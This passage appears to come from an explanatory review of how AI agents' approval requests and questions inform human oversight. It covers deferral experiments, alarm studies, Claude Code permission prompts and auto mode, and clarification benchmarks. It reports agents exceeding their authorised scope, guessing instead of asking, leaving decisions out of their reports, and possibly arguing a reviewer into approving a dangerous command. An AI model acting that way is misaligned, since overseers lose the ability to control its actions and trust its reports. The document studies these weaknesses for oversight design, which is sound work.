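Training made the assistant's requests far more informative. If 20% of steps are risky, then by Bayes' rule a request at the start of training would raise the probability of risk to about 32%, and a request after training would raise it to about 86%. The effect varied between runs. One trained assistant still asked at 19.3% of safe steps, and a request from it would raise the probability to only about 56%. The overseer in the experiment could not use this information because it never saw the requests.

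### What the models had to learn

The players coordinated almost perfectly, but the task made this easy. Both started from the same model and read the same description of each step. Claude wrote these descriptions knowing which steps were risky. They don't label risks explicitly, but the one for setting the guests' access mentions that the user gave no end time. The assistant has instructions to ask when a task is underspecified, and the overseer has instructions to step in when a task needs clarification. Two models that each learned separately to spot missing information would also ask and oversee at the same steps.

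Overman and Bayati report no comparison with models trained in this way, so we cannot tell from the experiment how much the game itself contributed. The starting rates also made it unlikely that the models would get stuck with neither player moving first. The first risky step in the party scenario carries an expected penalty of 32, so asking is worthwhile there if the overseer intervenes more than about 9% of the time. The overseer began by intervening 85% of the time.

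Overman and Bayati claim in their abstract that the framework reduces safety violations in realistic, open-ended environments. For the tool-use experiment, they report rewards and rates of asking and overseeing, but no rate of violations. The rates they report imply a large improvement. At the start of training, at least one of the two players failed to act at between 15% and 30% of risky steps, and afterwards at no more than 0.8%. But the experiment used a fixed map where oversight at a risky step always works, so the overseer never had to judge a proposal or find a better one. They also report results only for "all 10 successful training runs", which leaves open whether other runs failed.

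The training method credited each choice only with the reward from the same step. That suits scenarios with immediate penalties, but it would not teach either model to avoid harm that appears later.

A person would also struggle to get so much practice. The models came close to 100% at risky steps within 50 rounds of 16 scenarios, or 800 practice tasks, and learned partly by making mistakes. Overman and Bayati acknowledge that the players need a safe place to train together. They consider this feasible when the human is an expert, but harder when she knows less than the assistant about the job. Her only safe correction may then be to stop the work, which could teach the assistant not to ask.

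The paper's summary for general readers warns that people stop giving useful answers if an AI asks too often. The experiment represented this burden as a fixed penalty of 3 per request, but the overseer model's attention did not decline as requests accumulated.

Other research casts doubt on whether a language model can stand in for a person here. *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (2026) compared 31 simulated users with 451 people on the same 165 tasks. The simulated users were more uniform and cooperative than the people, and they objected less often when something went wrong. Wang and Hu (2026), in *Can LLM User-Proxies Stand In for Humans in Reliance Measurement?*, examined a decision closer to the choice between trusting and overseeing. In an earlier study, people saw the beginning of an AI's answer and chose whether to rely on it or look the answer up themselves.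 When Wang and Hu gave language models the same kind of choice and balanced the order of the options, even the closest model's reliance rates differed from the human rates by 22.5 percentage points on average.

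## Experiments with people who are told that a machine has deferred

Several experiments have tested people directly instead of using language models, which are imperfect stand-ins for them. Most concern *selective prediction*, in which a system answers the cases it is likely to get right and leaves the rest to a human. Researchers often estimate how well such a team will do by using answers that people gave earlier, without an AI involved. This method assumes that a person, like Garber and colleagues' human who ignores the signal, judges a case the same way whether or not she knows that a machine has declined to judge it.

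### Spotting animals in deferred photographs

*Role of Human-AI Interaction in Selective Prediction* (Bondi, Koster and colleagues, 2021) tested this assumption with photographs from motion-triggered cameras in the Serengeti. An AI sorted the pictures into those with and without animals, and deferred on the roughly 1% whose scores fell in an uncertain middle range. The researchers showed 80 deferred pictures to 198 people recruited online, who had to say whether each contained an animal. Half of the pictures did, and the AI's own guesses were right half the time.

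Each person saw 20 pictures with each of four messages: no information about the AI, a note that it had deferred, its prediction, or both. Nobody knew that the AI had deferred on all 80. The average accuracy was:

| | Not told of the deferral | Told of the deferral |
|---|---|---|
| Prediction hidden | 58.4% | **61.9%** |
| Prediction shown | about 56.5% | about 59% |

(The paper prints the figures in the top row, and its overall averages imply the others.)

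Telling people that the AI had deferred, without showing them its prediction, raised their accuracy by 3.5 percentage points. The predictions did harm because people followed incorrect ones. On pictures the AI had misjudged, people who saw only its prediction were right 41.9% of the time, compared with 50.6% for the other messages. Correct predictions helped less, because most people already agreed with them.

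The note about the deferral could only have helped people by showing that a picture was hard, since deferred pictures were as likely to contain an animal as not. Bondi and colleagues think people therefore concentrated more, and suggest that later studies record response times to check.

A sign of difficulty is different evidence from a request in the database or warehouse examples, which raises the probability of danger. It gives the human a reason to look more closely, but that helps only if there is something for her to find. In the File Deletion Game, she had no way to see the code.

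### Clinicians who read "the model defers to you"

*Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall* (Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues, 2025) reports a preregistered experiment in which 259 clinicians in nine US states read descriptions of real hospital patients. The patients were short of breath because of pneumonia, heart failure, chronic lung disease or a combination of these. Each condition has its own treatment, so each patient required three decisions.

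Every clinician treated three patients without AI and then six with it. For 125 clinicians, the AI always displayed its estimate for all three conditions. For the other 134, it withheld some estimates, about nine in ten of them wrong, and displayed "the model defers to you" instead. These clinicians first had to confirm that a deferral meant the AI might or might not think the patient had the condition. For the conditions with unreliable estimates, the results were:

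| | No AI | Estimate shown | AI defers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct treatment decisions | 62% | 50% | 55% |
| Needed treatments missed | 31% | 41% | **42%** |
| Unneeded treatments given | 40% | 55% | 41% |

Compared with having no AI, having one that deferred led to a statistically significant rise in missed treatments but no statistically significant difference in accuracy. Hiding the bad estimates prevented the extra unneeded treatments but none of the extra missed ones. When a patient needed treatment, clinicians were as likely to miss it after a deferral as after seeing the bad estimates, most of which wrongly called the condition unlikely.

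Jabbour and colleagues suggest that clinicians may have taken a deferral to mean that the condition was absent, despite having confirmed that it did not mean this. Or the conditions with visible estimates may have come to mind more easily. If either explanation were right, there should also have been fewer unneeded treatments than without AI. There was no such drop, although the estimates of that rate are imprecise. Fatigue may also have contributed, because the cases without AI always came first. But fatigue alone would not easily explain why missed treatments rose by 13 points among clinicians who had never used such a tool in practice and by only 2 among those who had. This comparison was exploratory, however, and the clinicians who had used such a tool were also older and more often physicians.

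The hospital and Serengeti studies both found that people judge a case differently when they know a machine has deferred, and that hiding a bad prediction is better than showing it. Their results differ on whether the deferral itself helps. The clinicians rated cases as slightly harder when the AI deferred on part of them, but they did not become more accurate. They also saw an incomplete set of estimates, whereas each Serengeti picture required only one judgment.

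### Learning which cases a machine defers

A human could also learn from the mix of cases that a machine sends her. In *Too Much of the Same*, Pesenti, Teso and colleagues (2026) tested three deferral methods on chest X-rays. About 3% of the X-rays in the training data showed a collapsed lung. Systems that deferred about 10% of all images deferred 38% to 48% of those with a collapsed lung. If the condition is as common among new patients as in the training data, Bayes' rule implies that a deferral raises its probability from 3% to between 12% and 16%.

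Pesenti and colleagues tested how a lopsided mix of images affects people by asking 226 participants to classify 150 galaxy images as smooth or not smooth. All images came from a pool that an AI had deferred. In one group, half of the images were smooth, while in the other two groups, 90% were of one type. All participants got the same instructions, and none learned whether their answers were right.

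People classified each type of galaxy less accurately when it was more common. They classified 79% of smooth galaxies correctly when these were rare, 72% when they made up half of the images, and 62% when they made up 90%.

People in the lopsided groups could have been right 90% of the time by always naming the more common type of image. They were right about 65% of the time and did not improve over the 150 images. They seem to have expected a more even mix. The longer they had given the same answer, the more likely they were to be wrong when they switched, much as students start to doubt a long run of the same letter on a multiple-choice test.

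These people did not work out the machine's policy from the cases they received, and their assumption about it made them less accurate. Without feedback or a description of the policy, they had little chance of correcting that assumption. Pesenti and colleagues suggest warning users that deferred cases may be unevenly distributed.

If an AI gives advice only when it is likely to help, people should also give that advice more weight. Wolczynski, Liel and colleagues (2026), in *The Differential Effects of AI Abstention on Advice Acceptance*, tested whether they do in a preregistered experiment with 455 people who each made eight financial decisions. One group had an AI that always gave advice. The researchers told the other group that its AI would advise only when it judged its input to be beneficial, and this AI twice displayed "No advice available". On the last two decisions, both groups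 received the same kind of sound advice.

Among the 115 people who rated their own financial skills highest, the selective policy raised acceptance of this advice from 38% to 53%. Among the other 340, acceptance fell from 73% to 68%, a difference that could be due to chance. Both groups had the same reason to trust the selective AI more, so Bayesian reasoning alone does not explain the result. Wolczynski and colleagues argue that confident people find it tiring to compare every recommendation with their own judgment. The experiment's design may also exaggerate the effect. When the selective AI stayed silent, the other AI recommended a different good option, even to people who had already chosen well, and confident people may have resented that.

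### How false alarms change responses

None of these experiments varied how often a referral concerned a real problem. Alarm researchers have for decades varied how often an alarm is real, and they call the tendency to stop responding after many false alarms the *cry-wolf effect*.

In *Decision-making and response strategies in interaction with alarms*, Manzey, Gérard and Wiczorek (2014) had 56 students run a simulated chemical plant. An alarm system inspected containers of the finished product while the students worked on another task. It went off for 80% of the faulty containers and 40% of the good ones. The researchers varied how common faults were across five groups, so that 10%, 30%, 50%, 70% or 90% of a group's alarms were true. The students practiced on 100 containers with feedback and then saw the exact figures. They earned two points for each right decision and lost two for each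 wrong one.

By the second half of the experiment, students responded to about 16% of alarms when 10% were true, and to almost all when 70% or 90% were true. In between, the average response rate rose roughly in step with the share of true alarms, but individual students differed widely. Of the 35 students for whom at most half of the alarms were true, 16 ignored at least nine alarms in ten, 16 responded to some and not others, and three responded to practically all.

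Responding to only some alarms makes little sense here, because the students could not tell true alarms from false ones. If 30% of alarms are true, ignoring them all earns an average of 0.8 points per alarm. The students in that group who mixed their responses reacted to 47% of alarms, which earns only about 0.05 points per alarm. In *probability matching*, people respond to about the same share of alarms as are true. In an earlier experiment with 138 students, reported in *Human Probability Matching Behaviour In Response To Alarms Of Varying Reliability* (Bliss, Gilson and Deaton, 1995), about 90% did this and about 10% used an all-or-none rule. In Manzey and colleagues' experiment, 35 of the 56 students used an all-or-none rule.

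### Ignoring an alarm and discounting it

A student who lets a container pass despite an alarm may be ignoring the alarm and deciding as if it had never gone off. She may instead be rationally discounting it, which means she revises her estimate of the danger but finds it still too low to justify a response.

In the group where 10% of alarms were true, about 5% of containers were faulty. An alarm raised the probability of a fault to 10%, and a green light lowered it to 2%. Students lost the same number of points for either kind of mistake, so letting the container pass was right in both cases. But if missing a fault had been more than nine times as bad as reworking a good container, a student who discounted alarms would have responded to every one, while a student who ignored them would still have responded to none. The warehouse operator, whose threshold is 34%, should likewise act on some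 warnings that are more often false than true.

The two attitudes also lead to different behavior when people can check an alarm. In a second experiment, Manzey and colleagues gave 80 students a button that revealed whether a container was really faulty. Checking took about eight seconds, during which the students could not do their other task. Even when only 10% of alarms were true, students checked almost all of them, and no student ignored 90% or more. This group made the right decision after 98% of alarms. The group in which 90% of alarms were true made the right decision after 87%, because students often responded without checking.

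So the students disregarded many unreliable alarms when they had no way to tell which were true, but still investigated them when they could check. Checking reduced how much they got done in their other task. In the three groups where at most half of the alarms were true, students completed about 61 orders when they could check, compared with 75 when they could not.

In a third experiment, with 60 students, making a check take 14 seconds changed little. In a fourth, another 60 students had to do an additional task at the same time, and the cry-wolf effect partly returned. When 10% of alarms were true, these students ignored most alarms, although they could have checked them.

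Field data also suggest that people can stay responsive despite a high rate of false alarms. *False alerts in the ATC conflict alert system* examined 497 warnings to air traffic controllers that two aircraft might get too close. Almost half were false, but facilities with more false warnings did not have more missed or delayed responses to true ones. Controllers often acted before the warning came, which suggests that they were watching the aircraft themselves and did not depend on the alert.

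### Which model of the human fits

These people's decisions changed when they learned that a machine had deferred, and their responses to alarms depended on how many were true, so Garber and colleagues' model of a human who ignores the signal is a poor general description of them. Their other model, a human who knows the assistant's policy and draws the right conclusion from a request, fits best where people have practiced with feedback and know how often warnings are right. Among the students for whom 70% or 90% of alarms were true, 16 of 21 followed the best rule almost without exception. With less reliable alarms, people came closest to this model when they could check whether an alarm was true and were not too busy.

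Without such preparation, people react to a deferral but decide for themselves what it means. The clinicians treated fewer of the patients who needed treatment, and the people sorting galaxies expected a balance that did not exist. Neither of the two standard models describes this behavior, and it can be worse than ignoring the deferral, as it was in the game with two numbers.

When most warnings are false and people are busy or unable to check them, many behave like the human who ignores the signal, but often for a different reason. Explaining the robot's policy would help Tong's operator. The students who dismissed alarms already knew how often the alarms were right, so an explanation would not change their minds. Fewer false alarms or an easy way to check them would.

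The alarm studies may overstate how readily people will heed an assistant, because a red light, unlike a bare "Proceed?", already means danger to most people.

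## Approval requests in coding agents

Developers who work with coding agents may answer requests for approval many times an hour. Claude Code, a widely used agent from the AI company Anthropic, edits files and runs commands on the developer's own computer. According to Anthropic's *Beyond permission prompts*, it originally read files freely but asked before changing anything or running a command, apart from a few harmless commands such as one that prints text. The program around the model triggers these requests, whether or not the model is uncertain. Claude Code also stops when the model decides to ask a question, for instance because the developer wants it to delete "the old branch" and there are three old branches.

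When a rule triggers an approval request, the developer learns only that the action is of a listed type. The rule covers both safe and harmful actions of that type, so the request gives her no evidence about whether this one is safe. A request that the model chose to make can indicate doubt, because the model could have gone ahead without asking and usually does.

### When both kinds of request look the same

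Suppose an agent takes 1,000 actions, of which 20 would do harm. Left to itself, the model would ask about 12 of the harmful actions and 28 of the safe ones. A fixed rule also requires approval for half of all actions, and the types on its list are no more dangerous than the rest. The rule therefore adds requests for half of the actions that the model would not have asked about:

| | Harmful | Safe | Share that is harmful |
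|---|---|---|---|
| All actions | 20 | 980 | 2.0% |
| Model chooses to ask | 12 | 28 | 30.0% |
| Only the rule requires a request | 4 | 476 | 0.8% |
| All requests together | 16 | 504 | 3.1% |

If the developer can tell that the model chose to make a request, then by Bayes' rule her estimate of the probability of harm rises from 2% to 30%. If all requests appear in the same dialog, it rises only to about 3%.

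The model's own decisions to ask for approval are as well founded as before, but the requests required by the rule obscure them. A harmful action is 21 times as likely as a safe one to prompt a request the model chose to make, but only 1.6 times as likely to prompt any request, whether chosen by the model or required by the rule.

Suppose an overseer studies a command closely only if it seems at least 10% likely to be harmful. With separate dialogs, she studies 40 requests and finds 12 of the 20 harmful actions. With a single dialog, she studies none, because given what she can see, no request reaches that 10% threshold.

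In practice, lists of actions that require approval pick out the riskier types, such as deleting files. A request triggered by such a list is therefore about a riskier action than average, but the developer could have learned that by reading the command.

### How often developers approve

Claude Code users accept 93% of permission prompts according to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, and 97% according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). These rates alone don't show that users have stopped reading the prompts, because a developer who reads every command will still approve 97% of them if 97% are fine.

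Anthropic tested whether people notice a dangerous command. A research vendor had 1,053 paid testers work with a coding agent, and partway through each session the vendor replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

The low refusal rate is better evidence of *approval fatigue*, in which people pay less attention to each request as requests accumulate, than of a reasonable expectation of safety. After 50 harmless prompts, it is reasonable to expect another, but anyone who read these commands could have seen that they were dangerous. Similarly, busy students in the laboratory experiment ignored most alarms when few were true. The testers may have been less careful than developers are with their own work, since they used an environment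 built for the study and had nothing of their own to lose.

Anthropic ran the same commands through *auto mode*, in which a second AI model reviews the agent's actions in place of the user. The published totals imply the following breakdown:

| | Auto mode blocks | Auto mode allows |
|---|---|---|
| Tester refuses | 137 | 6 |
| Tester approves | 800 | 110 |

Auto mode caught 89% of the commands. If the testers had also reviewed everything, the number caught would have risen only from 937 to 943. Anthropic had an interest in the comparison, since it published these results when it made auto mode the default for most individual and team subscribers. But the gap is too large for modest flaws in the study to explain.

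Users reject 39% of the plans that Claude Code presents before starting work, but only 3% of its permission prompts. A plan gives developers more to disagree with, and they may reject one just to change a detail, so the difference doesn't only reflect how carefully they review. Still, it suggests that the habit of approving is specific to frequent, routine prompts.

### How oversight changes with experience

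In February 2026, Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) reported how users' habits change as they get to know the agent. People with fewer than 50 sessions let Claude Code run without any manual approval in about 20% of sessions. By 750 sessions, the share was over 40%. Interruptions also became more common, rising from 5% of turns among new users to about 9% among experienced ones. (A turn lasts from when the agent starts working until it stops.)

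Anthropic interprets this as a shift from approving each action to watching and stepping in. That is plausible, but part of the rise would occur even if people weren't watching more closely. A new user who dislikes a command can refuse it at the prompt, whereas someone who has turned the prompts off has to interrupt the agent. People also interrupt for reasons unrelated to safety. In 32% of interruptions, they were adding technical context or corrections, and in 17% the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much.

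The model stopped to ask for clarification more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest. Among actions that agents took through Anthropic's API, human involvement fell from 87% on the simplest tasks to 67% on the most complex. These findings come from different sets of users, but they suggest that the requests a model chooses to make become more important when people can no longer approve every step.

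Most of these stops are not warnings. Claude Code stopped for these reasons, among others:

| Reason for stopping | Share of stops |
|---|---|
| Offer a choice between approaches | 35% |
| Gather diagnostic information or test results | 21% |
| Clarify a vague or incomplete request | 13% |
| Obtain missing credentials or access | 12% |
| Get approval or confirmation before acting | 11% |

So a developer who knew only that the agent had stopped would have little reason to suspect danger. Claude itself sorted the stops into these categories, and Anthropic warns that the model may stop at the wrong moments or ask unnecessary questions.

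These rates are all for one company's product. OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, has a comparable mode called Auto-review, but Anthropic's article compares the two only on how well they resist malicious instructions hidden in web pages and other material.

### What a model's question reveals

How much a developer can learn from a model's decision to ask for approval depends on when the model asks. In *Coding Agents Are Guessing*, Ji, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested when models ask, using 69 routine tasks in running software systems, such as deleting stale branches or rolling back a release. They wrote 32 versions of each instruction, varying how clearly it stated the intended action, how precisely it identified what to act on, and how much damage a mistake could do. They turned off approval prompts triggered by rules, so every question was the model's own choice.

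Claude Code, running a small 2025 model called Claude Haiku 4.5, asked a question in 42.0% of low-stakes runs and 47.1% of high-stakes runs. The likelihood ratio, which compares how often the agent asks in the two situations, is

0.471 / 0.420 ≈ 1.12

If 5% of a developer's tasks are high-stakes, a question from this agent raises the probability that the current task is high-stakes to only 5.6%. The database assistant in the opening example had a ratio of eight, which raised the same 5% to about 30%.

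The agent's questions were better evidence that something was missing from the instruction. It asked more often as the object became harder to identify. It asked in 30.2% of runs when the intended action was clear and in 63.1% when it was fairly vague, but in only 49.6% at the vaguest level. Ji and colleagues explain that an agent can easily ask which of three branches the user means, while a very vague instruction gives it nothing specific to ask about. The agent also has nothing specific to ask when the stakes are high but no fact is missing.

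A developer can work with an agent like this if she knows the stakes herself. The agent's question alerts her to a gap in her instruction, and she decides how much the gap matters. She cannot rely on the agent to stop just because an action is dangerous.

An agent's failure to ask for approval isn't reassuring either. Across the five combinations of model and agent program that Ji and colleagues tested, the agents often guessed. When they acted on an instruction that named the object exactly, they did the right thing and nothing more in 67.9% of runs. That share fell to 8.6% when the instruction identified the object least clearly.

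The program around the model also affects how often it asks. One OpenAI model asked in 31.8% of runs in OpenAI's own Codex but only 10.5% in OpenCode, a different agent program. Ji and colleagues suspect that Codex makes asking easier by giving the model an explicit tool for it. A developer who keeps the same model but changes the program may therefore have to relearn what its questions mean.

### Needed and needless questions

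For *ClarifyCodeBench*, Fang, Li and colleagues (2026) deleted one to three details from each of a set of complete programming problems and wrote down the question that would recover each detail. In one problem, the model has to output "the square of A + B", which could mean (A + B)² or A² + B. The models they tested mostly asked too few questions, and more time to reason made little difference. Claude Sonnet 4.5 asked an average of 0.29 questions per problem when about 1.65 were necessary, and 0.24 when it reasoned at length first.

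In October, Fang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *CONTRA*, used the same benchmark on newer models and added 80 problems with nothing missing. Their figures imply the following numbers of questions for every 100 missing details:

| Model | Needed questions it asks | Needed questions it omits | Needless questions it asks |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 15 | 85 | 10 |
| Grok 4.5 | 16 | 84 | 22 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 32 | 68 | 39 |

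GPT-5.5 rarely asks questions, but about 59% of those it asks are necessary, so they deserve attention. Gemini 3.1 Pro finds twice as many of the gaps in the instructions, and about 45% of its questions are necessary. If any of the three models asks nothing, the developer still can't conclude that her instructions were complete. The test may overstate the number of needless questions, because it counts sensible questions as needless if the researchers hadn't anticipated them.

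They also compared two agent programs running the same model, Qwen3.8-27B. Claude Code asked a question on 5% of the problems with nothing missing, and OpenHands, an open-source program, on 32.5%. Despite asking more often, OpenHands found only slightly more of the missing details, 8.4% compared with 6.3% for Claude Code.

Deciding to ask seems to be harder for models than using the answers. In *HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)* (2026), models completed 64% to 88% of software tasks within three attempts when they had all the information from the start. When they had to recognize that something was missing and ask a person for it, the best model completed 12%.

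The newest models do well if the procedure sets aside time for questions. In *SWE-Clar*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) gave them 100 tasks based on paid freelance jobs and told them to clarify the important details with a simulated client before writing any code. On a separate test of how well they then understood the client's requirements, GPT-6 Astra scored 87.5%, Claude Fable 5.1 84.3% and Claude Opus 5 84.0%. But when an agent asks questions on every job, the client can learn only from what it asks, not from the fact that it asked.

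A high likelihood ratio is also of little use if it concerns something the user already knows. *PersonaCUABench* (2026) tested agents that operate a computer on behalf of different kinds of users. On tasks that required an action, the agents asked in 78% of cases when the user had told them to let her review the action first, and in 16% when she had told them to act. The ratio is 4.9, but it shows only that the agents mostly followed her instructions. Of the 609 questions they asked across all tasks, 24% concerned a requirement she had left out and 53% one she had already stated.

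### Whether approval amounts to oversight

When OpenAI introduced an agent mode for ChatGPT in 2025, it told users they were always in control because the agent would ask permission before any consequential action. In *The Oversight Fallacy*, a report for the research institute Data & Society, Passi and Singh (2026) dispute that a chance to say no gives people control. They did fieldwork with a computational biology laboratory that tests how well agents such as Claude Code and Codex perform ordinary research tasks.

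Some researchers argue that to intervene usefully, a person needs to know what the agent can and can't do, see what it is doing, and be able to redirect it in time. Without these, an approval prompt only looks like supervision. The user may become what they call a "moral crumple zone", taking the blame for a failure she couldn't have prevented. They also warn that a more reliable agent can be harder to oversee, because people grow complacent when it rarely fails.

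Passi and Singh want designers to put interruptions at points where a person can still change the outcome, and to make results easier to trace back to the steps that led to them. They don't want people to approve every action, since agents would then lose much of their practical value. They ask organizations that use agents to give reviewers time, training and authority, and access to the records when something goes wrong.

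Their evidence comes from a laboratory that examines agents' outputs and logs after a run, so it is better evidence of what reviewers need than of how often approval fails. Anthropic's experiment provides an estimate of how often approval fails, but it also complicates their argument. The testers who approved a plainly dangerous command could see it and could have refused it, but they were inattentive, and more information on the screen might have made them more so.

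Anthropic agrees that routine approval is weak protection. It believes people can oversee an agent effectively without approving everything, as long as they can step in when it matters. The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* reports that the company also warns lawmakers against requiring approval for every action, because this would add friction without necessarily adding safety. Anthropic puts much of its effort into limiting what an agent can access.

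Anthropic supports auto mode with a comparison of real sessions that its safety systems had flagged. Of the flagged sessions with manual approval, 6.3% contained a seriously harmful action that the user hadn't explicitly asked for, compared with 2.4% of the flagged sessions in auto mode. Users chose their own mode, so other differences between the two groups may explain part of the gap.

Automatic review answers the objection about attention better than the one about responsibility. A developer who never saw the command is even less able to prevent the damage than one who clicked "approve" without reading it. The records and independent review that Passi and Singh demand become more important if the same company supplies both the agent and the automatic reviewer.

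### Fewer rule-triggered requests

Removing routine requests makes the remaining ones more informative. A *sandbox* lets the agent work freely within certain folders and internet addresses but requires the developer's approval to go beyond them. In Anthropic's internal use, sandboxing reduced permission prompts by 84%. If the same cut applied to the rule-triggered requests in the earlier example, 77 of the 480 would remain. The chance that a request concerned a harmful action would rise from 3% to 11%, even if all requests still looked alike.

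Auto mode largely replaces the fixed list with an estimate of risk. Actions that change nothing, such as reading a file, go ahead without a check, as do edits inside the project, which the developer can review and undo. The second model checks most of the rest. In Anthropic's tests, the complete system blocked 0.4% of harmless actions and missed 17% of 52 real actions that had gone beyond what the user authorized. When blocked, the agent usually looks for a safer route or asks the developer. After three blocks in a row, or twenty in a session, Claude Code returns to manual approval.

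A request that follows such a block is far stronger evidence that an action is unauthorized than a routine prompt is. On these figures, auto mode is about 200 times as likely to block an unauthorized action as a harmless one. If one action in 1,000 is unauthorized, a blocked action has about a 17% chance of being unauthorized.

Removing an approval request also removes the human's chance to veto that action. In the example, about three more harmful actions would run without approval, although the sandbox might contain the damage. A fixed rule also has an advantage over any model's judgment, because it still works when the model is confidently wrong. Anthropic acknowledges that auto mode may be a step backward for someone who reviews every command carefully, and it still recommends that people check high-stakes changes to live systems themselves.

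The results of Ji and colleagues suggest keeping fixed rules for deployment and traffic control, where agents exceeded the proper scope in 60% of runs, and for infrastructure, where they did so in 77%. The rate was no higher than 38% for any other kind of work. A rule could also cover only irreversible actions. In Anthropic's study of autonomy, these made up 0.8% of the actions agents took through its programming interface, so such a rule would rarely interrupt anyone.

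### Labels that explain the request

A dialog could show whether a rule or the model triggered it and, if it was the model, what the model was uncertain about. "This command changes files outside the project" and "I found two databases with this name" call for different responses. In the earlier example, this label alone would let the overseer once again infer a 30% probability of harm when the model chose to ask. A separate label for requests to confirm an action would also distinguish these requests, which make up 11% of Claude Code's stops, from the much larger number that offer a choice or ask for a password.

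The drawback is that developers would have good reason to skim requests with the rule label, since only 0.8% of them concern harmful actions in the example. Yet those requests include four harmful actions that the model had not noticed. A company that wants people to catch such actions has to keep the requests rare as well as label them.

An agent's explanation can also mislead. Anthropic hides the agent's own messages from the model that reviews its actions, because the agent might argue persuasively that a dangerous command was safe. Such an argument could also persuade a developer who reads it. The program around the agent's model can partly guard against this by writing the rule labels itself and always showing the exact command beside the model's description of it.

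### Fuller reports of what the agent decided

An agent that doesn't ask can still tell the developer afterwards which choices it made for her. Fang and colleagues show why this is needed with the example of a request to add support for Brotli, a compression format, to a Python library. The agent reports that it has added Brotli and updated the instructions. It doesn't mention that Brotli support needs a newer version of another package than the library requires, so some users won't have the feature.

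An add-on for Claude Code lists the decisions an agent makes when a request leaves something open. One process extracts them from the agent's report, while a second examines the request and the code without seeing that report. Of the 262 decisions listed across 40 small tasks, 116 (44%) were missing from the agent's report and found only by the second process. The share of reported decisions with a full explanation rose from 2.9% to 46.3%, where a full explanation covers what the request left open, what the agent did and what it might have done instead.

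These figures measure how complete a Claude model judged the reports to be. The researchers did not test whether the reports save developers effort or improve their code, and leave that to future work. In the Brotli demonstration, the agent spent 40 seconds on the code, and the add-on took another 90 seconds to produce its report. A developer who gets five extra decisions to read after every small change may soon treat them the way she treats permission prompts.

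The report also comes too late for her to veto the action. This matters little for a file edit, which she can reverse, but a great deal for a command that deletes a database. Before running such a command, the agent would have to include the same information in its approval request.

### Rewarding useful questions

An assistant that gains freedom by looking capable has a reason to ask too rarely, as the earlier example about reputation showed. Ji and colleagues think that rewarding finished tasks during training has a similar effect. They recommend rewarding models for asking when the object or scope is unclear and for acting when the instruction is complete. Anthropic says it trains Claude to ask clarifying questions about ambiguous tasks.

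An agent rewarded simply for asking questions would ask too many. *CLEAT* (2026) compares several methods for teaching agents to ask for clarification and shows that agents that ask about equally often can differ substantially in how accurately they judge whether a question is necessary. *Asking What Matters* (2026) rewarded a model for questions that were relevant to the task and that the user could answer. The trained model solved as many tasks as GPT-5 while asking an average of 3.0 questions, compared with GPT-5's 5.1. A simulated user answered the questions, so it is uncertain how real developers would respond.

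A company can also add a second model that looks for missing information, without retraining the first. *Ask or Assume?* (2026) reports that such a pair asked few questions on simple tasks and more on complex ones. When Fang and colleagues tested the method with GPT-5.5, the share of missing details it found rose from 15% to 20%, but the share of its questions that were necessary fell from 59% to 34%.

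Rewarding useful questions is easier in a benchmark than in a product. The people who build a benchmark know which details they removed, whereas a company usually can't tell whether a question its agent didn't ask would have changed the result. The company can easily count finished tasks and interruptions, and an agent that asks less does better on both measures. Anthropic, for instance, promotes auto mode partly by reporting that business customers who use it submit about 25% more code changes. To counter this, a company could have people inspect a random sample of the actions its agent took without asking, and penalize the agent in training for those it should have asked about.
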